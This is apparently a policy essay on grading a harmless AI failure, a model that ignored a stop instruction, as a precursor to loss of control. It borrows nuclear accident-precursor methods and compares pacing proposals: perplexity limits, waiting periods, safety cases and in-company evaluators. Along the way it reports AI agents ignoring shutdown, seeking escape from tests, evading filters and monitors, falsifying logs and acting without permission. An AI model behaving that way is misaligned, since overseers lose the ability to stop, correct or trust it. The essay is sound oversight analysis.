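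The goal also affects how much time developers have to correct the fault, and this can matter much more than the change in P(C). Suppose they have an even chance of finding a lasting fix in each six-month period. If C is three years away, there are six such periods, and the probability that the fault survives them all is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If C is one year away, the probability is 0.5², or 25%. P(F given C) is therefore sixteen times higher when C is one year away than when it is three.

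Real faults won't follow such a neat rule, since some are easy to fix and others may resist every attempt. But the effect is large enough that an assessor should be strict about dates. Most of the dates in the companies' statements are forecasts, and an assessor should not multiply a grade by sixteen because a chief executive guesses "a couple of years". Measured progress towards an automated researcher is a better basis for adjusting the grade.

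The developer's goal also affects whether a harmless failure counts as a precursor. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an unwanted event that caused no loss but could have "under different conditions or in a different environment". For the model that ignored the stop instruction, a busy hospital network would be a different environment. Whether a much stronger successor also counts as a different condition depends on whether anyone is going to build one, so the developer's plans are relevant.

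### How nuclear regulators grade a harmless failure

Since 1979, the NRC has graded such events, which it calls accident sequence precursors, by the probability that they would lead to reactor core damage. It set up the programme shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, when it urgently wanted to know how close other plants had come to core damage.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If something disrupts the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts take that event as given and estimate the conditional probability of core damage. If equipment was out of order but nothing disrupted the plant, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. When both apply, they use the higher figure.

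| NRC grade | Probability of core damage, or increase in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in a million; the threshold for a reactor shutdown can be higher | The NRC records it and tracks the trend |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 | The NRC also tracks these as a separate group |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 | The NRC includes it in its reports to Congress |

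One case on the NRC's list closely resembles the ignored stop instruction. In early 1983, both automatic breakers at the Salem 1 reactor failed to open when they should have shut it down. An operator shut it down manually about three seconds later, and the same thing happened three days afterwards. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 5 in 1,000, which made this a significant precursor even though manual shutdown had worked both times.

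The highest figure on the list is for Browns Ferry in 1975, where an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling. Workers kept the core cool by other means. The NRC later estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. The workers' improvised fixes depended partly on spare parts that nobody had been required to keep in stock, and a good outcome that took that much luck is weak evidence of safety.

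A fault doesn't have to be dramatic to count. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant burned for 41 minutes and caused an automatic shutdown. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below the threshold applied to a shutdown at that plant, so the fire did not count as a precursor. A backup generator at Susquehanna that was out of order for 96 days did count as a precursor, even though nothing visible happened. By the same logic, a monitor that has silently missed bad behaviour for three months may deserve a higher severity grade than a model that openly refuses to stop and then loses power.

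The NRC also screens out most events. Of 165 reports in 2024, it dismissed 141 at the first stage and analysed the other 24. Nine of those were precursors, and it found a tenth precursor through an inspection. Over the ten years to 2024, two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, an assessor will do more good by studying a few of them closely than by raising every grade a little.

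For the ignored stop instruction, the NRC would ask how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too. The only one left was the machine's power switch. If that works 99 times in 100, the chance that the model would have kept running was 1 in 100. A successor with copies in several data centres could keep running after somebody switched off one machine, so the switch would offer less protection against the same fault. Because the developer says it aims to build superintelligence, it may be worth calculating the risk for such a successor too.

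### Where the comparison with reactors fails

The NRC's method is hard to apply to AI, first because nobody has a reliable map of how an ignored instruction leads to loss of control. The NRC's analysts use diagrams called event trees, which show what has to fail, and in what order, before the core is damaged. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that traditional hazard analysis works well when engineers can trace failures to broken components and the system doesn't learn or develop new abilities. AI systems may not meet either condition. Unlike reactor parts, they can also look for ways around their restrictions, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they looked for a way out of their test.

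Core damage is a physical state that engineers can recognise, but loss of control is harder to define. The International AI Safety Report's definition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", and people could disagree for months about what counts as "extremely costly". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no workable definition in aviation, defence or nuclear safety that transferred to AI, and proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. An assessor could at least use these to say which outcome a failure might lead to.

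The NRC also grades an event by what could have happened at the plant where it occurred, not by the reactors its owner hopes to build. An assessor who counts an AI developer's stated goal is estimating the danger from a system that does not yet exist, so the estimate will be much less certain than the NRC's.

Reporting is also weaker in AI than in nuclear power. American nuclear plants must by law report certain events, and the NRC keeps resident inspectors at every site. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance as "virtually absolute". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, and no agreement on whether a harmless event counts as an incident. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported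 38.3% of the incidents. Most of these were ordinary service problems, and a model that hides what it is doing would be harder to catch.

For these reasons, an assessor should not use the NRC's thresholds. A claim that a failure carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss of control would be a guess, but readers could mistake it for a measurement.

The NRC's early years are a better model. According to Sattison, the NRC began with crude event trees that treated all plants of one type alike. Reviewers went through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and picked out 169 precursors, relying heavily on judgement. They looked for simple signs, such as a safety system that failed when it was needed, two or more failures together, or an event that unfolded differently from what the designers expected. The first events to which the NRC applied a numerical cut-off were those of 1987. AI assessors could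 start with the same simple signs and add numbers once they have enough cases.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and tests them on ten cases. Loss of control by the developer triggers escalation even without confirmed harm, just as a single case of smallpox triggers a report to the World Health Organization. A near miss triggers a lower-level alert if it reveals a fault that could affect other systems. Incidents with a common cause count together, so several small failures can add up to a serious one.

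None of the eight criteria concerns what the developer wants to build. A failure that caused no harm can therefore get a high grade without any reference to superintelligence, and an assessor who distrusts the companies' statements loses little by leaving them out at first. But Gomez and colleagues also argue that escalating before any harm makes sense when, among other things, there is little time to intervene. The developer's plans and progress are relevant to how much time there is.

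### Cheap talk and marketing

O'Sullivan calls the companies' warnings about superintelligence "politics masked as predictions", and thinks they help bring in investment and keep regulation light. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that the warnings can have these effects without bad faith. A leader who admits that AI is dangerous sounds serious, and the promised benefits then draw attention away from the danger. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how companies present building AGI as an ethical duty, which makes a commercial project harder to question.

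An assessor can accept nearly all of this objection. If companies talk about superintelligence equally often whether or not they will build it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement should not change P(C). If the weakest companies exaggerate most to attract investors, the ratio is below 1 and a grand statement should lower P(C). The objection is therefore a good reason to choose a small number.

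In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) extends the criticism to spending, arguing that investing trillions of dollars in hardware that quickly loses its value is a sign of a speculative bubble, not of approaching superintelligence. If so, data centres are also poor evidence for P(C). His argument was easier to believe when he wrote it in November 2025 than after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers. An overvalued company can still build dangerous models, so measured capability should count for more than the company's spending or public statements.

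### Capability matters more than intention

Critics can also say that risk comes from what a system can do, whatever its maker intends. If two companies run identical models and only one of them talks about superintelligence, both models are equally dangerous today. A company could also develop a dangerous capability without aiming for it.

This is correct about present models, which is why the assessor grades them first without considering the developer's goal. For future models, the goal matters only as a way to predict capability, and it is often not the best way. If the assessor has good measurements of how fast a developer's models are improving, the assessor should rely mostly on those.

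The assessor still has reason not to wait until the capability exists. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds it unpromising to rely on switching off a superintelligence once it becomes threatening, because such a system would expect the attempt and prepare for it. This might not be true of every strong system, and a developer might get several chances to correct a moderately superhuman one. But fixing the failure is easier and more certain while cutting the model's power still stops it.

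### Rewarding silence

If a stated goal brings extra scrutiny, the most candid developer would be penalised, and companies would have a reason to stop stating their goals. The public would then know less about what they intend.

The invented figures show how strong the incentive could be. If 60% of the developers that will reach C state the goal, the other 40% keep quiet, so silence is evidence too:

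| How the assessor counts the statement | P(C) if the developer states the goal | P(C) if it says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 3 (double counting) | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood ratio of 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Just by keeping quiet, a company could cut its apparent risk by about three quarters with double counting, or by a little over a quarter with the smaller ratio.

An assessor should not give even that smaller discount. Once companies know that silence lowers their grades, cautious and reckless developers alike will stay silent, and their silence will no longer be evidence of anything. It is better to infer a quiet company's goal from its research programme, hiring and computing power, and to grade it as if it had said the same as its rivals. Silence may also cost a company money, if O'Sullivan is right that talk of superintelligence brings it in. Some incentive to say less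 will remain, which is another reason to give the statement little weight.

### Attention to present harms

O'Sullivan also complains that such talk draws attention away from present harms. *Nature* made a similar point in an editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to that editorial.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms, its benefits or nothing at all. The headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost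 jobs. Participants remained more concerned about these immediate harms than about existential threats throughout.

In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats did rate the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this finding was borderline, and the effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. The study measured people's opinions just after they read headlines. O'Sullivan is more worried about where governments direct their staff and money, which a survey of the public can't show.

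For an assessor with a fixed number of hours, a week spent tracing what a harmless failure might lead to takes time away from investigating a system that is wrongly refusing people benefits. The best way to protect cases of actual harm is to grade that harm first and never let the developer's stated goal lower the grade or move the case down the queue.

### Better preparation

A developer that openly aims at superintelligence may think harder about controlling it. If so, the statement raises P(C) but lowers P(F given C). Suppose better preparation halves the second figure from 0.05 to 0.025:

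0.23 × 0.025 × 1,000 = 5.8

The risk falls below the original 10, so the company that named the goal should get a lower grade than one that did not.

This is possible, and the formula allows for it, but the developers' record gives little reason to assume it. Meta, xAI and Alibaba have all stated the goal, at least through their chief executives, and all got the lowest grade for existential safety in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. The assessor should lower P(F given C) when a developer shows that it has found the cause of a fault and that the fix still works in its next model, but not when it only says that it takes control seriously.

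### A procedure for the assessor

The risk thresholds for the NRC's colour-coded grades of inspection findings rise by factors of ten. Suppose an AI assessor uses bands that wide for minor, serious and critical failures, and that cases are spread evenly across each band on a logarithmic scale. Raising the risk from 10 to 11.5 would then move about one case in sixteen into a higher band, while the double-counted rise to 21 would move about one in three. The developer's stated goal alone should therefore change the grade only in borderline cases. The larger changes come from the systems that the goal brings into the assessment and from the time left to fix the fault.

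An assessor can apply this in eight steps:

1. Describe the failure without naming the developer. Record what people tried to do, what the system did and what finally stopped it.
2. Grade the actual harm. Nothing in the later steps can lower this grade.
3. Grade what the same model could have done in any place where the developer or its customers run it. List the safeguards that were left and how likely each was to work.
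4. Separate faults in the model from faults in the test or the working environment, and group the failure with earlier ones that had the same cause.
5. Write down the developer's goal, its source and its date. Turn it into a capability that somebody could test and a period of years. If the developer says nothing, infer the goal from its conduct.
6. Estimate P(C) from measured capability, spending and milestones. Then add the statement, counting only what it reveals beyond those, and keep both figures.
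7. Estimate P(F given C) by asking whether later models will share the cause, how long a fix would take and how much time remains. Write out the path from this failure to a serious accident. If nobody can describe a plausible path, do not call the failure a precursor.
8. Set the final grade, explain how much of it comes from the goal, and name a date and the evidence that would change it.

This procedure can give the same ignored instruction different grades, as four invented developers show. In every case the model caused no harm and could have caused little where it was running, so the failure's grade after step 3 is minor.

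| What the developer says | What the developer does | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
| It is building superintelligence | Trains research agents with the same method as the failed model, and has met its recent milestones | Serious, as a precursor |
| Nothing about its goal | The same | Serious, as a precursor |
| It is building superintelligence | Has little computing power and no research programme | Minor, with a review if its resources grow |
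| It sells a shopping assistant | Rents the model from another company | Minor for this developer; the assessor sends the case to the company that trained the model |

The first two developers get the same grade because they do the same things, and the third gets a lower grade despite its announcement. In the fourth case, which is easy to miss, a harmless fault in a shop's chatbot may be the first sign of a problem in a model that the model's developer also uses for research.

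### Signs of misuse

The simplest check is to give the file to a second assessor with the developer's name and statements removed. If the two grades differ by more than one band, the first assessor was probably grading the company's reputation. Several other signs are worth looking for:

- The grade goes up after a speech, although the developer's models, spending and plans have not changed.
- Nearly every failure at a leading company comes out as critical. The NRC dismisses about 85% of its reports at the first stage, and a system that dismisses nothing can't tell anyone what to look at first.
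- The assessor uses a near date for superintelligence to raise the grade, but a distant one to argue that the developer has time to fix the fault.
- Companies have begun to remove the word "superintelligence" from their websites while their research continues as before.
- Cases with real victims wait longer than they did before assessors began to count the goal.

A grade that only rises is also suspect. If a developer drops its plan to automate research, or shows that three successive models stop when told to, the assessor should be able to say which number changed and lower the grade.

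## Setting conditions for the next step

A higher grade for a failure achieves little unless it changes what the developer does next. For a company that aims at superintelligence, the next step is usually a more capable model. The practical response is therefore to set a condition the company must meet before it trains that model or uses it for research. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed several such conditions: limits tied to a measurement, waiting periods, safety cases, and outside evaluators working inside the company.

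Comparing them requires a few more details about the case of the model that ignored a stop instruction. Suppose the model is the developer's newest and finished training three weeks ago. Staff already use it for AI research and plan to start training its successor next month.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI published a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, for shared limits based partly on perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, testers take text that the model did not see in training and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

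log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The log-perplexity is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", because pretraining works by lowering it.

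Pachocki gave these figures for OpenAI's models. The perplexities assume natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Reason usefully in written steps |
| The model behind OpenAI's surge of mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solve open problems in mathematics |
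| The next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

On that assumption, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from about 37% to 47% between the first ChatGPT and the model that solved open problems. Because a small change in this probability corresponds to a very large change in ability, a limit based on it would need very precise measurement.

Pachocki argues that new abilities arise mainly in pretraining and that later stages of training draw them out. Benchmarks become less informative as models master them, but he expects perplexity to remain useful. He also worries that AI could soon find better ways to pretrain models, which might produce an "avalanche" of advances as early as 2027. Better methods get more out of the same hardware, so a limit on perplexity would account for much of the progress that a limit on computing power would miss.

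Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well in the next window, and models to notice more often that they are being tested or trained. But he set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

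He listed four problems himself:

- Labs use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is impossible to predict. Close to that floor, a small improvement in the score means a large gain in intelligence.

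Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 removes a sixth of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.40, but more than a third if it is 0.60. Developers who agreed on equal steps could be allowing much larger jumps in ability each time.

Comparing labs' models is difficult partly because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.00. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second appears worse. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. In the meantime, Microsoft has tested one of its base models on OpenAI's data, using the same tokens, and reported a comparable score of 0.819,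 according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

That arrangement depended on OpenAI's permission. The test text is OpenAI's internal codebase, which outsiders can't see, so they can't verify the figures. Publishing the text would let them check, but also let any lab train on it and get a misleadingly good score. An independent body could keep a test set secret, though somebody would have to set up that body.

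A limit also has to correspond to some danger, and nobody can yet say which abilities will appear at 0.70. Pachocki accepts that researchers didn't know in advance what would appear at the earlier levels either. Developers can therefore use a perplexity limit to decide when to stop and examine a model, but the number alone doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, because labs measure loss in different units. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

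Loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and gets rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index devised by Epoch AI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
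| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit would have missed almost all the progress in between.

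Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks they could change their training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. If OpenAI's test measured a lab on code, for instance, the lab might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later. Pachocki himself writes that progress can blur the line between stages of training.

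The third drawback is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage, and he says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This fits the Hugging Face attack, where many of the agents had impossible tasks.

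Kaplan also cites misalignment scores from Anthropic's automated tests, which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2 (lower is better). More pretraining therefore does not seem to make models behave worse. He warns that the larger models are more aware of being tested, which complicates this evidence. He also concedes part of OpenAI's point about monitoring, because models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

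He would instead keep tracking loss and add three measurements: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these with outside auditors working in the company and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one.

The two proposals are more similar than they first appear, because Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had already admitted that perplexity misses reasoning. Kaplan's list is better for grading a failed stop instruction because it includes a direct test of whether a model can get past its monitors. But that list requires testing a finished model, whereas loss is available after pretraining and helps forecast how strong the finished model will be.

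Capability tests are also becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A sensible rule would stop work when any one measure crossed its limit, so that a developer would gain little by manipulating just one. This would cause more false alarms, which would delay the developer, but they are much easier to correct than a missed danger.

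Neither company favours a simple cap on computing power. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, some with far fewer, so a cap at that level would not have restricted those models.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period doesn't require anyone to measure intelligence precisely. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, but exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for any model much more capable than those before it, and a qualified agency could extend that wait.

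La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports the comparison with a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is good because the wait matters more as AI speeds up research. If each generation of models takes six months to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8% and a 90-day wait lengthens it by half. If AI shortens the cycle to one month, the 14-day wait lengthens it by nearly half and the 90-day wait makes it four times as long.

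These figures assume that research stops while the new model waits. In practice, people and older models continue the research, so the slowdown would be smaller.

The wait also gives developers time to correct a fault. In the earlier example, they had an even chance of finding a lasting fix in each six-month period. If the dangerous capability were delayed by the full length of the wait, a 14-day wait would lower the chance that the fault survived by about 5%, and a 90-day wait by about 29%. Several waits in a row would lower it further.

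However, finding the cause of a fault may take longer than two weeks. METR accepts that it could take months in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic's promise also doesn't depend on what anyone finds, so the company may still use the model even if people spend the 14 days looking and understand the fault no better.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. The boundary is hard to draw even in good faith. Research into why agents ignore stop instructions is plainly safety work, but agents that follow instructions more reliably are also better products, and probably better at building the next model.

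In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest counting doubtful cases as capabilities work. They want to limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, and think it much better to count some harmless work than to miss work that speeds up progress. Counting everything would be simplest, but would also stop a company from using its remaining computing power for safety. Their approach also suits a waiting period, as long as someone outside the company applies the definition.

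Even an outside referee would have to decide which models trigger the wait. If the wait applies only to a model that is "much more capable", a developer could avoid it by releasing five improvements, each too small to count, instead of one large one. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait.

### Amodei's five principles

The longer wait is part of an outline for legislation in Amodei's November essay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed account of the outline, which would apply only to frontier companies:

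1. Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
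3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, in an arrangement resembling bank supervision.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, starting with the 60 to 90 days.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. A qualified agency sets the thresholds.

The principles go further than OpenAI's condition of November 2025 and Meta's board review because they cover training and internal use and give someone other than the developer the power to say no. Amodei would let American states set stricter rules and would keep companies liable for harm even when they complied. But the outline contains no threshold values, and "unacceptable" could mean almost anything until a regulator defines it.

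Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doesn't know how anyone could specify them so that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game them if they wanted to. He says even Anthropic has written one safety document to satisfy a California law and keeps a separate policy "for real". He has the same doubt about compulsory testing, since the leading labs already test their models and testing matters only if a bad result stops something.

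Others think the outline is too weak regardless of its details. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Under Amodei's principles, a company could still build superintelligence if safety kept up at every threshold.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer makes a claim, such as "no agent in this training run can continue for more than ten seconds after staff tell it to stop", and gives the evidence for it. The developer therefore has to find the gaps in its own argument, which a fixed checklist might miss.

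On 29 September 2026, nine days after one of its agents got past a network filter, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

- To train models to behave, developers clean up faulty tasks, avoid rewarding cheats and penalise attempts to exploit the test. They track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further work. Automated graders do not see the model's reasoning, so training gives it less cause to disguise what it writes.
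- To contain models, developers use partly trained versions to attack their own sandboxes and look for gaps. They store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.
- To monitor models, developers run a live system that catches as much misbehaviour as possible. It can alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before harm follows.

The automatic pause most directly addresses the failed stop instruction, because it doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. The tamper-proof records address the Hugging Face agents' attempts to falsify their logs.

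OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts the plan would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

Several layers of protection can look stronger in a safety case than they are. Suppose an agent ignores a stop instruction one time in ten despite its training, the monitor misses one case in twenty, and the automatic pause fails one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, all three coincide once in 20,000 times. But if the agents that misbehave are also good at hiding it, the monitor might miss half of those cases, and the figure becomes one in 2,000.

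The evidence for the training layer is uncertain too. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that it can't test a model in every possible situation, and it relies on more limited tests. It studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for and found, contrary to what most people would expect, that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models, but a safety case shouldn't treat a test score as the real failure rate.

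For now, the developer decides whether its own model is ready for the next step. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which is weaker than requiring either to approve them. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools.

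OpenAI's review can stop a product's release. Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about its actions than its predecessor and pushed ahead without permission. Altman called withholding it part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. Safety and commercial judgement therefore both favoured withholding it. A harder test would be a model that safety reviewers opposed releasing despite customer demand.

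An outside body might eventually judge such cases. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. If the three companies run it themselves, it would help make their standards consistent but would not be independent.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could check whether a company has met the conditions it set for itself. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting a permanent team of them, and OpenAI soon did the same. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express reports that the evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models.

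Both companies have begun, but Mowshowitz says neither gives evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

Deep access to Anthropic let METR estimate how much AI speeds up the company's research, which outsiders could not have done from public sources. However, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that the public version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the report and Anthropic's policy, as saying that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

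Cotra's reading may be wrong, and Anthropic may interpret its threshold differently. Even so, an evaluator inside the company who reached the same conclusion could report it but could not force Anthropic to act. Bank supervisors are more effective because a regulator with legal powers reads their reports.

### The failed stop instruction under each condition

In the extended case, the model has been in use for three weeks and its successor starts training next month. The conditions would then have these effects:

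| Condition | What it would halt | For how long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | The successor's training, but only if it was about to cross the limit | Until developers reach the monitoring milestone | The labs that agree to the limit; they have not set one |
| Kaplan's wider measurements | Further development, if the model's ability to evade monitors or speed up research passed a limit | Until safeguards improve | Unsettled |
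| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Nothing, because the wait ended a week ago | No time | Anthropic |
| Amodei's legal wait | The model's use in building its successor | Another 39 to 69 days, or longer if extended | A qualified agency, if there were such a law |
| Amodei's power to block models | Internal use of the model, the successor's training, or both | Until the risk is acceptable | A regulator, if there were such a law |
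| OpenAI's safety case | The affected run, if the monitor noticed; possibly the next stage of development | Until staff and safety reviewers are satisfied | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | No time | They report, and the company or a regulator decides |

The legal wait would give the developer several more weeks only because of when the model ignored the instruction. If that had happened on the model's hundredth day, the wait would have done nothing. A perplexity limit has a similar weakness, since the failure matters only when a new model approaches the limit. The failure would then be good evidence that developers had not reached their milestone.

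Of the conditions here, the failure itself would probably trigger only the safety case and the regulator's power to block. These two also depend most on who makes the decision. A developer with a rival two weeks behind has a strong reason to accept a quick fix, and a regulator may not know enough to tell a quick fix from a lasting one. Embedded evaluators could help with both problems by giving the regulator a view of the evidence independent of the company's management.

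An assessor who graded the failure as a serious precursor could also ask for a narrower condition. Before the model did any more capability research or the successor began reinforcement learning, the developer would have to find the cause, fix it, and show outside testers that the corrected model stops when told. By the statistical rule used for Google DeepMind's shutdown tests, 3,000 trials without a failure would still allow a true failure rate of up to about 0.1%. The testers would therefore need a second way to halt the model that worked even if it disobeyed. They would also have to repeat the trials on the successor, because the same kind of fault has returned in OpenAI's models.

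## What regulators can do with a stated goal

An assessor can recommend that a developer fix a fault before training its next model, but the developer can refuse unless a law backs the recommendation. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed or proposed several laws that cover frontier models. To judge whether a particular law would help with the model that ignored a stop instruction, an assessor needs to know what triggers the law, whether it mentions loss of control, and whether the developer's stated goal of superintelligence has any legal effect.

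### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, regulators presume a model meets this standard once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on grounds such as its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users.

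The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. It describes this risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which fits the ignored stop instruction well. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have to comply with the Act in some other way.

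The ignored instruction would not have to be reported as a serious incident, because the Act's definition requires harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A signatory would still have to revise its risk assessment if the failure undermined its reasons for thinking the model acceptably safe.

The Act comes closest to giving a company's statements legal effect in its definition of "intended purpose". Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends for an AI system, as shown in its instructions, technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". A company that advertises software for screening job applicants therefore can't avoid the strict rules on hiring systems by writing in the manual that nobody should use it for hiring.

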